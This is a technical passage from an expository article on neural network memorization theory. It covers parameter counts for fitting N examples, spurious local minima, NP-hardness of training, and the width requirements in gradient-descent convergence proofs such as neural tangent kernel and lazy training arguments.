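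This network has nearly 4,000 layers by the formulas of Vardi and colleagues. A fully connected layer of width 12 has 156 parameters, so the network has up to 620,000 in total, far more than N and more than the 240,601 in the network with two hidden layers. Counted the same way, the deep network has fewer than one parameter per example only when there are tens of millions of examples. Vardi and colleagues preferred a simple proof to small constants, so a more careful construction would need fewer parameters.

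Yang and Yang warn that bit extraction may be sensitive to numerical errors. Each application of φ doubles any error in the stored number, as the table of digits shows. Small errors in the inputs are less of a problem. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) proves that a network with about √N parameters of about √N bits each can still give the correct label throughout a sufficiently small ball around every input.

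### Real labels and very close inputs

If the labels may be any real numbers in an interval, an exact fit takes at least N parameters at any depth. Yang and Yang show this by fixing the inputs and treating the N outputs as a function of the P parameters. For a ReLU network this function is continuous and piecewise polynomial, and such a function cannot map a P-dimensional space onto an N-dimensional cube if P < N. With one parameter and two examples, for instance, the possible pairs of outputs form a curve in the plane, which cannot pass through every point of a square. If the labels come from a finite list, the curve only has to pass through finitely many points, so this argument does not apply.

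Approximate fits avoid this limit. If an error of ε is acceptable, we can divide the interval into about 1/ε pieces and treat each piece as a class. Vardi and colleagues note that the parameter count then grows only with log(1/ε).

Very close inputs have a similar effect even when there are only two labels. Siegel proves that if the separation may be smaller than e^(−cN), for a certain constant c, a ReLU network needs at least N/6 parameters. The proof places T = 1/δ evenly spaced points on an interval and chooses N/2 separate pairs of neighbours. The network must give a positive output at the left point of each pair and a negative one at the right. The number of ways to choose the pairs grows like T^(N/2). A single setting of the weights can fit only a limited share of these choices, because the number of times the output can change sign does not depend on T. Across all settings of its weights,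 the network must therefore produce on the order of T^(N/2) sign patterns as T grows, but with P parameters it can produce only on the order of T^P. Once T is exponentially large in N, P has to be of order N.

The number of parameters needed is unknown between these cases. For example, if δ is e^(−√N), Yang and Yang's narrow networks have about N^(3/4) parameters, but the paper's lower bound is only of order √N.

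For binary labels, only inputs with different labels need to be a minimum distance apart. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) prove this weaker separation condition is enough in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, using networks with width 6 and about √N layers. They also prove that, for almost any data distribution with this separation, some networks with about √N parameters fit the training data but predict new data poorly.

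### Can gradient descent find these networks?

Yu and colleagues point out that a randomised algorithm can compute the weights directly in polynomial time. It draws a random direction for the projection, which works with probability one half, and draws again if that direction fails. The rest is sorting and arithmetic. But this algorithm encodes the labels directly in the digits of the weights, whereas gradient descent would have to reach such weights in small steps from a random start.

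Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training can fit N examples with significantly fewer than N parameters. Yang and Yang (2026) leave open whether gradient descent can achieve their trade-off between width and depth, and no later theorem seems to have settled either question. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) notes that convergence proofs for deep networks work when the number of parameters P is well above N, while a fit for separated data exists when P is well above √N. The usual convergence proofs cannot cover P smaller than N, because they need the N-by-P Jacobian to have rank N and its rank is at most P.

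One difficulty may be that a small step in w can improve one label but make the others wrong. In the block of three points, raising w from 45 to 46 changes only the third label, from 1 to 2, but raising it to 48 changes all three, to 3, 0 and 0.

A theorem about the triangle function supports the same conclusion. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) considers a target that alternates between +1 and −1 on 2^n equal intervals, which a network of depth n can represent. It proves that gradient descent from a standard random start barely reduces the loss in any number of steps polynomial in n, because the gradient is exponentially small. The proof uses the average loss over all inputs and covers differentiable activations, not ReLUs. It also concerns learning one particular function, and a network could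 fit N given points without forming a triangle function.

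## Why might gradient descent miss a fit that exists?

Gradient descent can miss a fit because it uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. It stops wherever that slope is zero, and in a neural network this can happen while the loss is still high. The constructions in the previous sections avoid the problem by computing the weights directly from the data.

### What a zero gradient implies

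For the squared loss, the gradient is the transposed Jacobian times the list of N training errors, ∇loss(θ) = Jᵀ(f − y). Each of its P entries is a sum of the errors, weighted by how strongly one parameter affects each output. At a stationary point all these sums are zero:

Jᵀ(f − y) = 0.

Where J has rank N, the equation's only solution is f = y, so any stationary point there fits the data exactly. If the rank is lower, some non-zero lists of errors also solve the equation, and to first order no small change in the weights reduces those errors. The rank can be lower than N even when the network has at least N parameters. An exact fit is still possible in that case, since the errors can be zero whatever the rank of J.

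In practice the gradient becomes small without ever being exactly zero. If s is the smallest of the N singular values of J, then

loss(θ) ≤ ‖∇loss(θ)‖² / (2s²).

When the gradient has length 0.001, the loss is at most 0.0000005 if s = 1, but it can be as high as 0.5 if s = 0.001. Training can therefore become very slow far from a fit when the Jacobian is nearly singular.

### Two units that both ignore an example

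A very small ReLU network can fail in this way. Take the inputs −1 and 1, both with label 1, and two units without biases:

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁x) + v₂σ(w₂x).

The weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1 give f(x) = |x|, which fits both examples. The first unit fits the positive input and the second fits the negative one.

Now start training from w₁ = 1, w₂ = ½ and v₁ = v₂ = ½. Both incoming weights are positive, so both units output zero at x = −1. The network outputs 0.75 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, for a loss of about 0.53. The Jacobian has one row for each input:

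| Input | w₁ | w₂ | v₁ | v₂ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | −¼ |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The error at x = −1 is larger, but its row is zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. With small steps, gradient descent increases all four weights until the output at x = 1 reaches 1. The incoming weights stay positive, so the output at x = −1 never changes and training stops at a loss of ½. This point is a spurious local minimum, meaning no small change in the weights lowers the loss, although a better setting exists.

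Extra units make this trap less likely. The network ignores one of the inputs only if all the incoming weights start with the same sign. If the m weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that they all share a sign is 2^(1−m), which is one half for two units and 1 in 512 for ten.

### A fit close to the starting point

A fit can exist very close to a random start, even in a narrow network. Zhang and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and an even width m ≥ 2N/d. They assume the inputs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution and the activation is strongly smooth, which includes tanh but not ReLU. The width is the same as in the earlier result for smooth activations, which is 20 units in the running example.

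The theorem requires a mirrored initialisation. Half the units receive random weights as usual. Each remaining unit is paired with one of these, and has the same incoming weights and the negative of its outgoing weight. The contributions of each pair cancel, so the network initially outputs zero on every input.

With probability one, the Jacobian with respect to the hidden weights has rank N at this initialisation. The width includes a factor of two because mirrored units give proportional columns of the Jacobian. Only half of the md columns can therefore add to its rank, so md/2 must be at least N.

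Because the rank is N, the inverse function theorem implies that small changes in the hidden weights can move the N outputs in any direction. Some small change therefore moves them from zero to 0.01 times the labels, and multiplying every outgoing weight by 100 then gives the labels exactly. This multiplication would not work from an ordinary start, because the initial outputs are not zero and would be magnified too.

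For any sufficiently small ε, the theorem therefore gives an exact fit whose hidden weights lie within ε of their starting values. But the outgoing weights have to grow as ε shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

The hidden weights do have to move a little. If they stayed fixed and m were less than N, the feature matrix would have rank at most m, so there would be some labellings that no outgoing weights could fit.

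Zhang and colleagues also prove that every stationary point in this neighbourhood fits the data, provided no outgoing weight is zero, because the Jacobian keeps rank N there. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent stays in the neighbourhood, and there may be stationary points outside it that don't fit the data.

### Keeping the weights in the neighbourhood

Zhang and colleagues change the training problem to keep the weights within a permitted region. They keep the outgoing weights in opposite pairs throughout training, bound them away from zero, and limit the ratio between any two of them. They also confine the hidden weights to a ball of radius ε around their starting point. They train with projected gradient descent, which moves any weights that have left the permitted region back to its nearest point after each gradient step.

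A constraint can create new points where gradient descent gets stuck, because the downhill direction may point out of the ball. But the paper's second theorem shows that the loss is O(ε²) at every Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, which is a point where no permitted small move lowers the loss to first order.

At a KKT point on the edge of the ball, the direction of steepest descent for the hidden weights points directly away from their initial values. Because the mirrored network starts at zero output, its outputs are nearly proportional to the displacement of the hidden weights, so moving slightly further out would multiply them all by nearly the same factor. Increasing the outgoing weights has the same effect, and the constraints allow it. If this lowered the loss, the point would not be a KKT point. Any remaining gradient can therefore come only from the small departure from proportionality,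 so it must be small. Because the Jacobian has rank N, a small gradient implies a small loss.

The theorem describes the end points of training but does not prove that the algorithm reaches one. Zhang and colleagues expect projected gradient descent to converge to a KKT point but leave the proof to future work. They prove that a fit exists near the mirrored start and that the constrained problem has no KKT points with high loss when ε is small. The evidence that constrained training succeeds and ordinary training fails is experimental.

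Their main experiment has 1,000 random inputs, each a vector of length one with 200 coordinates. Each input's label is the square of the sum of its coordinates. They trained tanh networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 1,200 units for two million iterations, tried seven learning rates for each setting and reported the best result. The theorem requires only ten units here, and even the 20-unit network has 4,000 hidden weights, four for every example.

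Ordinary training failed on the narrow networks, ending at points with a nearly singular Jacobian and a large loss. The constrained method reached a low loss at every width, so suitable weights existed for the narrow networks and ordinary training had failed to find them. Restricting ordinary training to the ball, without the method's other changes, did not help. When the ball was small and the network narrow, this restricted training also failed, either because the ball contained no fit or because training stopped at its edge.

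Any stationary point with positive loss must have a Jacobian of rank below N, so we would expect a nearly singular Jacobian wherever training gets stuck. The singular Jacobians support the view that the runs were stuck and had not merely run out of time, but they do not by themselves explain why the weights ended up there.

Keeping the hidden weights within a ball may also matter less than the theory suggests. The constrained method worked at every radius tested, including 1,000, which in effect removes the constraint. At that radius, the method still differs from ordinary training in its mirrored start and paired outgoing weights, so these probably account for part of the improvement.

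Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with randomly shuffled labels. With 1,024 hidden units, the constrained method fitted 99.3% of the labels using ReLUs and 98.7% using tanh after 1,000 passes through the data. The ReLU result suggests that the method can work beyond the smooth activations in the theorem, but they did not report results for ordinary training on the same task. The width is far above 2N/d, which is about 33 for these images.

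### Starting near a fit

Yun and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, makes rapid progress once the weights are close enough to a fit. Their theorem covers networks of any width and depth with piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, and any dataset that the network can fit, provided the loss is differentiable at the fit, θ*.

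Suppose training starts at a distance ε from θ*. The proof splits the displacement from θ* into two perpendicular parts. The first lies in the span of the gradients of the N outputs and changes the outputs to first order, while the second changes them only to second order. With a small enough step size, the first part shrinks by at least a constant factor in each pass through the data, until it is at most a constant times the square of the total distance from θ*.

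The loss is O(ε²) at the start and O(ε⁴) when this phase ends, and the weights are then at most 2ε from θ*. For ε = 0.01, ignoring the constants, the loss falls from about 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻⁸. The theorem does not cover training after this phase, and Yun and colleagues point out that training could oscillate near the fit or even diverge.

The theorem also doesn't show how to get near a fit. It requires gradient descent to start within a distance ρ of θ*, where ρ depends on θ* and is so small that no ReLU switches on or off for any training example within that distance. To choose such a start deliberately, we would already need to know θ* approximately.

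The nearby fit in Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not fill this gap. Its hidden weights are close to their initial values, but its outgoing weights are not, and Yun and colleagues' theorem does not cover its smooth activation. Proofs for very wide networks instead use the width to keep the Jacobian at rank N throughout training.

### Spurious minima in small networks

In the example with two inputs, gradient descent got stuck because of an unlucky combination of signs. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) shows that gradient descent can also get stuck often, even when another network of the same size generated the labels.

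They study a sum of ReLUs without biases, with every outgoing weight fixed at 1. A "teacher" network of k units produces the labels, and a "student" network of n units tries to match them. The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length one. The inputs have a Gaussian distribution, and the loss is the expected squared error over that distribution, not over a finite training set. A student with n = k can reach zero loss by copying the teacher.

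Safran and Shamir prove that spurious local minima exist for n = k at every size from 6 to 20, and for students with one extra unit when k is 8 or from 10 to 19. In their computer-assisted proof, they ran gradient descent until it nearly stopped, then used exact arithmetic to bound the gradient, the curvature and the rate at which the curvature changes. These bounds guarantee a true local minimum within two millionths of the final weights, with a loss well above zero. The result extends to inputs of any higher dimension and, when the dimension is high enough, to nearly all teachers with random Gaussian weights.

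They also ran gradient descent 1,000 times from random starts at each size up to 20 units. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified spurious minimum.

| Teacher units | Student of equal size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

With 20 teacher units and 20 student units, gradient descent failed 94% of the time. Adding one student unit made failure much rarer, but it helped less as the networks grew. Adding two eliminated failures at every size tested, although larger networks might need more.

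Later work partly explains why so few extra units help. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) studies several infinite families of symmetric spurious minima in this kind of problem. It proves that adding one unit turns the minima in one family into saddle points, which have a downhill direction, and that adding two does the same for the other families.

These results show how a network with just enough units can be hard to train, but they don't give a width in terms of N. The training data are in effect unlimited, and the labels come from a small network of the same kind rather than being arbitrary.

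### Spurious minima in networks of any width

Although a few extra units remove many bad minima, even a very wide network can still have some. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) prove this in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, disproving a classical theorem which claimed that networks with one hidden layer of at least N sigmoid units have none.

For ReLU networks, such a minimum is easy to construct. Two ReLUs can exactly fit the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, 0 and 1 by computing |x|. But suppose the biases are so large that every hidden unit is on for all three inputs, the outgoing weights are zero and the output bias is 2/3. Small changes in the weights leave every unit on, so the network's output on these inputs remains a straight line. The best-fitting straight line is the constant 2/3, with a loss of 1/3, so no small change can reduce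 the loss, however many units there are.

Ding and colleagues prove three results of this kind, under different conditions:

| Activation | Network | Inputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear on some interval, such as ReLU | Every hidden layer wider than d | Almost any, with N > d + 1 | Almost any that the network can fit |
| Smooth and curved somewhere, such as sigmoid | Any depth and width, with at least two units in the last hidden layer | Almost any, with N ≥ 3 and d²/2 + 3d/2 < N | Specially chosen |
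| Sigmoid | One hidden layer of at least N units | Almost any, with d = 1 and N > 5 | A set of positive volume |

With 10,000 examples, the condition on d in the middle row allows at most 139 input coordinates, which excludes the running example. The ReLU result covers that example only if every hidden layer has more than 1,000 units, so it does not cover the earlier network with two hidden layers of 200 units each.

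Training may never reach a bad minimum, even when one exists. In the example with three inputs, the biases have to be large enough to keep every unit on for all the data, which is unlikely with a random start. The minimum is also flat. Because the outgoing weights are zero, a unit's bend can move in among the data without changing the loss, and from there the loss can fall. Gradient descent does not take this route from the minimum, because the gradient there is zero.

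Ding and colleagues say their result does not necessarily mean that wide networks are hard to train. It does rule out the explanation that wide networks succeed because they have no bad local minima. A convergence proof must therefore show that training from the chosen initialisation avoids these minima.

### How hard is it to find a fit by any method?

Local minima are obstacles to gradient descent and similar methods. Complexity theory concerns whether any efficient algorithm could find the weights. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time. NP includes many puzzles and scheduling tasks with no known efficient solution, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem.

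Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights let a network of only three threshold units, two hidden and one output, classify a given set of binary inputs correctly (restated in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, 2026). In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020), Goel, Klivans and colleagues note that later authors often credited this result with proving hardness for ReLU networks too, although it is unclear how that would follow, and they give their own proofs for ReLUs.

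A single ReLU without a bias is easy to train if an exact fit exists. The weights must satisfy w·x = y for each example with a positive label y, and w·x ≤ 0 for each example with label 0. These conditions are linear, so linear programming finds the weights in polynomial time. If no exact fit exists, Goel and colleagues prove that minimising the squared loss is NP-hard.

With two or more ReLUs, a fit is hard to find even when one exists. If we knew which units were on for each example, the conditions for a fit would again be linear, but we would have to search over the possible patterns. For N points in d dimensions and m units, the best exact algorithm cited in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) takes time of order 2^m N^(dm), apart from a polynomial factor. With 10,000 points in the plane and four units, N^(dm) is 10³².

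Froese and Hertrich show that the difficulty remains even when inputs are low-dimensional. In their proof, a set of points in the plane forces four ReLUs to form a raised strip whose slope must come from a fixed list. The slope encodes a discrete choice, and a dataset built from many such sets encodes a logic puzzle. The network can fit the data if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

| Result | Hidden units | Input dimension | What is hard |
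|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Rivest | 2 threshold units | Not fixed | Deciding whether an exact fit exists |
| Goel and colleagues | 1 ReLU | Not fixed | Finding the lowest squared loss |
| Goel and colleagues | Any fixed number of ReLUs from 2 | Not fixed | Finding an exact fit that exists |
| Froese and Hertrich | Not fixed, but fewer than N ReLUs | 2 | Deciding whether an exact fit exists |
| Froese and Hertrich | 4 ReLUs | Not fixed | Deciding whether an exact fit exists, in time whose power of N does not grow with d |

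All these results concern the worst case. They imply that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, every efficient algorithm fails on some datasets. Those datasets may be as contrived as the strips in the plane, so the results do not show that random inputs or typical images are hard to fit.

The hardness results also concern very small errors. If the weights are bounded and a fit exists, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that reduces the average squared error to at most any chosen ε > 0. For a fixed ε and a fixed number of units, its running time is polynomial in the number of examples and the input dimension. As ε shrinks, the running time grows roughly like 2^(1/ε), and they show that such growth is unavoidable under a stronger complexity assumption.

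The problem is no longer NP-hard once the network is wide enough to fit every labelling. Froese and Hertrich restrict their problem to fewer than N ReLUs because a hidden layer of N ReLUs can always fit the data. The earlier constructions give efficient ways to compute a fit, both for one hidden layer of width N and for two hidden layers of width 2√N. NP-hardness therefore cannot explain why gradient descent would need more width than these constructions do.

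The results show that a larger network can be easier to train than the smallest one that fits a particular dataset. If two ReLUs generated the labels, finding two ReLUs that fit them is NP-hard in the worst case, but fitting the same labels with N ReLUs is easy.

### Is the extra width ever necessary?

Gradient descent sometimes needs more units than the smallest network that can fit the data. Two units can fit the inputs −1 and 1 in the earlier example, but training fails from a positive fraction of random starts, and making that failure rare takes more units. For larger problems, the hardness results imply that gradient descent with a polynomial number of steps cannot always find a two-ReLU fit when one exists, unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms.

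Neither argument shows how the width that gradient descent needs grows with N. None of these results proves, for example, that gradient descent needs width N on data that width √N can fit. The known failures at larger widths don't show this growth either. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, prove that with zero initial biases, gradient descent can fail with high probability at every large width on six points that six ReLUs can fit, so their theorem does not give a width at which training starts to work.

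## Where does a convergence proof use up width?

A convergence proof uses width first to make gradient descent effective at the random start, and then to keep it effective as the loss falls to zero. For one hidden layer and inputs in well-spread directions, the first takes about N/d units, times a logarithmic factor, and the second takes about N²/d. In the running example of 10,000 inputs with 1,000 numbers each, these widths are on the order of 100 and 100,000 units.

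### The gradient inequality

Write r = f − y for the list of N training errors and Φ = ½‖r‖² for the squared loss. The gradient is Jᵀr, so its squared length is

‖∇Φ‖² = rᵀJJᵀr = rᵀKr.

K = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel matrix, which has one row and one column for each training example. Its entry for two examples is the inner product of their gradients, which determines how far a small step that corrects one output also moves the other. If λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of K, then rᵀKr is at least λ_min(K)‖r‖². Since ‖r‖² = 2Φ,

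‖∇Φ‖² ≥ 2λ_min(K)Φ.

This is the earlier bound on the loss at a small gradient, with λ_min(K) in place of the squared singular value s². Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, takes it as the starting point for a convergence proof. If the steps are very small, training follows a continuous path, called gradient flow, along which the loss falls at the rate ‖∇Φ‖². If λ_min(K) stays above some μ > 0, then dΦ/dt ≤ −2μΦ, and therefore

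Φ(t) ≤ Φ(0)e^(−2μt).

For the ReLU network with two units and inputs 1 and −1, K is diagonal with entries 1.75 and 0 at the starting weights from which training got stuck. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0, so the inequality doesn't rule out a zero gradient while the loss is high. If w₂ starts at −½ instead of ½, each unit is on for one input and the diagonal entries are 1.25 and 0.5. Training then raises both outputs towards 1 and these entries grow, so the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−t).

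Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, call a lower bound of this kind the PL* condition, after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, and propose it as a replacement for convexity. When P > N, the exact fits typically form a curved surface of dimension P − N, so the loss is not convex even in a tiny region around a fit. The PL* condition has to hold only in a large enough ball around the starting point, and it implies that the ball contains an exact fit and that gradient descent converges to one.

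### From a good start to zero loss

Bombari and colleagues describe the usual proof as first showing that K is well conditioned at the start, then showing that it has not changed much by the time the loss reaches zero. The second step relies on a bound on how far the weights move. This bound avoids an apparent circularity, since the training time depends on K and the change in K depends on the training time.

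Along gradient flow, the weights move at speed ‖Jᵀr‖, and the length of the error list, ‖r‖, falls at the rate ‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖. Each unit of distance travelled therefore reduces ‖r‖ by ‖Jᵀr‖/‖r‖, which is at least √μ while λ_min(K) ≥ μ. Because ‖r‖ starts at ‖r₀‖ and cannot fall below zero, the path is at most ‖r₀‖/√μ long. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's 2018 theorem gives a bound four times as large for finite steps.

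Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of K at the start, so the smallest singular value of J is initially √λ. Changing a matrix moves its smallest singular value by at most the norm of the change (its largest singular value). So until J has changed by √λ/2, its smallest singular value is at least √λ/2 and λ_min(K) is at least λ/4. Until then, the weights have moved at most 2‖r₀‖/√λ.

If J cannot change by as much as √λ/2 within that distance, it never changes by that much during training. The bound λ_min(K) ≥ λ/4 then holds throughout, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−λt/2). The remaining step is to find how wide the network must be to keep the change in J below √λ/2.

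### One hidden layer, worked through

Consider the network

f(x) = m^(−1/2) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x),

where half the signs aⱼ are +1 and half are −1. Training changes only the hidden weights wⱼ, which start as independent standard Gaussians. The inputs have length one, and φ is a smooth activation with |φ″| ≤ M. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, treat this case, and the derivation here follows theirs in continuous time.

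The row of J for input xᵢ has one block of d numbers for each unit, and block j is m^(−1/2)aⱼφ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)xᵢ. The entry of K for inputs xᵢ and xₖ is therefore

(xᵢ·xₖ) × (1/m) Σⱼ φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)φ′(wⱼ·xₖ).

The second factor is an average over m independent random units. As m grows, it approaches its expected value, so λ approaches a limit that depends on the inputs and the activation but not on the width. Let X be the N-by-d matrix of inputs and ‖X‖ its largest singular value. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that, with high probability, λ at initialisation is at least half its limiting value once m exceeds a constant times ‖X‖² log N/λ.

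To bound the change in J, suppose the hidden weights move by ΔW, an m-by-d matrix. The weighted sums wⱼ·xᵢ then change by the entries of XΔWᵀ, and the root of the sum of their squares is at most ‖X‖ times the distance ‖ΔW‖ that the weights moved. The slopes φ′ change by at most M times as much. Each slope enters J multiplied by m^(−1/2) and by an input of length one, so

‖ΔJ‖ ≤ (M‖X‖/√m)‖ΔW‖.

The initial output on each example is a sum of m terms with mixed signs, each of size about m^(−1/2), so it is of order 1. If the labels are also of order 1, then ‖r₀‖ is of order √N, and the weights travel a distance of order √(N/λ). Over the longest possible path, 2‖r₀‖/√λ, the change in J must stay below √λ/2:

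(M‖X‖/√m) × (2‖r₀‖/√λ) < √λ/2.

Multiplying both sides by 2√m/√λ gives √m > 4M‖X‖‖r₀‖/λ. Squaring, and using that ‖r₀‖² is of order N, gives

m ≥ C·N‖X‖²/λ²

for a constant C that depends on the activation and the size of the labels.

More units help because each one needs to move less. If each unit moves by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, its contribution to the output changes by about 1/m, and m such changes add up to a change of order 1. Each slope changes by only about 1/√m, so the outputs can reach the labels while J barely changes.

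### What each factor costs

The factor N is the squared initial error, summed over the examples. More examples leave more error to remove, so the weights travel further.

The factor ‖X‖² measures how closely the inputs line up. This matters because moving the weights in one direction changes the slopes on all inputs that share that direction. Every row of X has length one, so the squared singular values of X add up to N. If all inputs have a large component in common, as images with nonnegative pixel values do, ‖X‖² is of order N and the required width is of order N²/λ². If the inputs are spread evenly over d dimensions and N ≥ d, each of the d squared singular values is about N/d, which gives a width of order N²/(dλ²).

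A smaller eigenvalue λ both lengthens the path and reduces how much J can change before K loses rank. For random inputs on the unit sphere and a smooth version of the ReLU, λ stays above a constant as long as N is at most of order d². The required width is then N² for inputs that line up and N²/d for well-spread inputs.

λ can also shrink as N grows. For ReLU networks on δ-separated data, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi rely on a lower bound of order δ/N², and with a value that small the factor 1/λ² alone would contribute N⁴/δ². Large exponents in convergence theorems can therefore come from a pessimistic estimate of λ as well as from the movement of the weights.

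In the running example with well-spread inputs and λ of order 1, the stability condition gives N²/d = 100,000 units, or 100 million parameters, ignoring constants. At that width, the weights move a distance of about 100, while the vector of initial weights has length about 10,000. The weighted sums also change by only about 1% on average. Requiring only a good start would take about (N/d) log N, or 92 units. The remaining factor of about 1,000 comes from the requirement that J stay nearly constant.

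For ReLUs, the bound on ΔJ fails because the slope jumps from 0 to 1 when a unit switches on. The proof therefore needs a count of the units that can switch, and some units start very close to switching for at least one input. This raises Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's condition to order N‖X‖⁶/λ⁴.

### Two limits set by rank

A convergence proof needs K to be invertible, and tracking the weights more carefully does not remove this requirement. K has the same rank as J, which has N rows and P columns, so K can be invertible only if P ≥ N. With fewer than N parameters, λ_min(K) is zero for all weights, and the gradient inequality reduces to ‖∇Φ‖² ≥ 0.

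A network can meet this limit without having N units in any layer. In a deep network, two adjacent hidden layers of width m have m² weights between them, so each example gives a list of m² derivatives of the network's output. Each derivative is the output of the unit the weight comes from, multiplied by the effect of the unit it leads to on the network's output. The N lists can be linearly independent once m² ≥ N. A width of √N therefore gives enough derivatives, but a proof still has to show that the lists are independent. Bombari and colleagues prove this for random inputs at slightly larger widths.

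Nguyen's proof uses only the outgoing weights of the last hidden layer. K is a sum of one matrix for each layer of weights, and none of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue. Dropping all but one of them can therefore only lower the smallest eigenvalue. The derivatives with respect to the outgoing weights are simply the last hidden layer's outputs, so if F is the N-by-m feature matrix of that layer,

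λ_min(K) ≥ λ_min(FFᵀ).

Nguyen only has to track F during training. This is much easier for ReLUs, because a unit's output changes gradually even when its slope jumps, so the proof does not have to count switching units. But F has rank at most m, so if m < N, the right-hand side is zero and the method proves nothing, even when K is invertible.

| Weights whose derivatives the proof uses | Derivatives per example | Width at which rank N is possible | Running example |
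|---|---|---|---|
| Into a single hidden layer | md | N/d | 10 |
| Between two hidden layers | m² | √N | 100 |
| Out of the last hidden layer | m | N | 10,000 |

At width N, the hidden weights do not need to be trained, as the earlier result on random hidden layers showed for smooth activations. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a version that also covers ReLUs, for m at least of order N log²N and inputs that keep the relevant eigenvalue away from zero. They conclude that theory should aim at smaller widths to explain more than what training the output layer alone achieves.

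Neither method can cover networks with P < N. In such a network K is singular at every parameter setting, including those that fit the data. Nguyen's condition implies P ≥ N, because a last hidden layer of N units already has N outgoing weights. Both methods therefore exclude the deep networks that store many labels in each weight, even though these networks can fit separated data.

A proof for P < N would have to show that the errors avoid the directions in which K is zero. For networks that are almost over-parameterised, Liu and colleagues suggest the weaker goal of requiring the PL* condition only while the loss is above some threshold. Training then reduces the loss to roughly that threshold, so the network fits the data approximately.

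Liu and colleagues argue by counting dimensions that the weights at which K is singular typically form a set of dimension N − 1 in the P-dimensional weight space. With exactly N parameters (P = N), this set acts as a wall that any path from one side to the other must cross. If P is much larger than N, the set is small relative to the space and most paths miss it.

### Larger outputs in place of more units

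The stability condition depends on the scale of the network's output as well as its width. Multiply the output by a constant α, so that the factor in front of the sum is α/√m. J and its rate of change both grow by a factor of α, and K grows by α². If ‖r₀‖ stays the same, the condition becomes

m ≥ C·N‖X‖²/(α²λ²),

where λ is still the eigenvalue for α = 1. Making α ten times larger reduces the required width by a factor of 100.

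‖r₀‖ stays the same as α grows only if the initial output is zero. Otherwise the initial output also grows with α, and the gain disappears. The mirrored initialisation described earlier makes the initial output zero, because its paired units cancel on every input.

In *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021), Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin prove both cases for Gaussian inputs, a smooth activation and N between d and a fixed power of d. At α of order 1, their theorem requires md to be of order N², which agrees with the derivation above. With a mirrored start and α large enough, it requires only that md be at least a constant times N log N. Stability then requires no extra width, and the width needed for a good start is close to the rank limit.

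Bombari and colleagues use the same technique in deep networks. They duplicate units so that the copies cancel, and they enlarge the outgoing weights. Zhang and colleagues do much the same in their proof that weights that fit the data exist close to a mirrored initialisation.

### Lazy training

Large width and large output scale have the same effect in these proofs: they keep J nearly constant. If J were exactly constant, the outputs would be

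f(θ₀) + J(θ₀)(θ − θ₀),

which is a linear function of the weights. The squared loss would then be convex, and gradient descent would reach zero loss whenever K was invertible. The proofs overcome the non-convexity of the training problem by staying where it is weak.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, identified this behaviour in the infinite-width limit. They proved that, as all hidden layers of a smooth network grow, the kernel approaches a fixed limit at random initialisation and stays there throughout training. Their theorem keeps the dataset fixed while the widths go to infinity, so it does not give a width in terms of N. Finite-width proofs obtain such a width by bounding how far K moves from its initial value.

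Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the phenomenon. Training is lazy if the network's path stays close to that of its linear approximation until training stops. For the squared loss, their test for laziness is that

‖r₀‖ × (rate of change of J) / ‖J‖²

is much smaller than 1. The stability condition in the convergence proof has the same form, but with the smallest singular value of J in place of the largest, so it is usually harder to satisfy. A network can be lazy and still take extremely long to fit the data, because K has some tiny eigenvalues.

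Chizat and colleagues argue that laziness comes from scale, not from over-parameterisation as such. Almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its initial output is zero and its output scale is large enough. Wide networks become lazy under the usual initialisation because, with the factor 1/√m, their gradients grow large compared with the change needed in each unit. With the factor 1/m instead, the ratio above no longer tends to zero as the width grows.

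Lazy training is still subject to the rank limit. Chizat and colleagues prove that when P < N, gradient flow converges to a local minimum close to the starting point, provided that the initial output is zero, the rank of J is constant near the starting point, and the output scale is large enough. This minimum generally does not fit the data, even if the network has a better one further away.

### Do these proofs describe how networks train?

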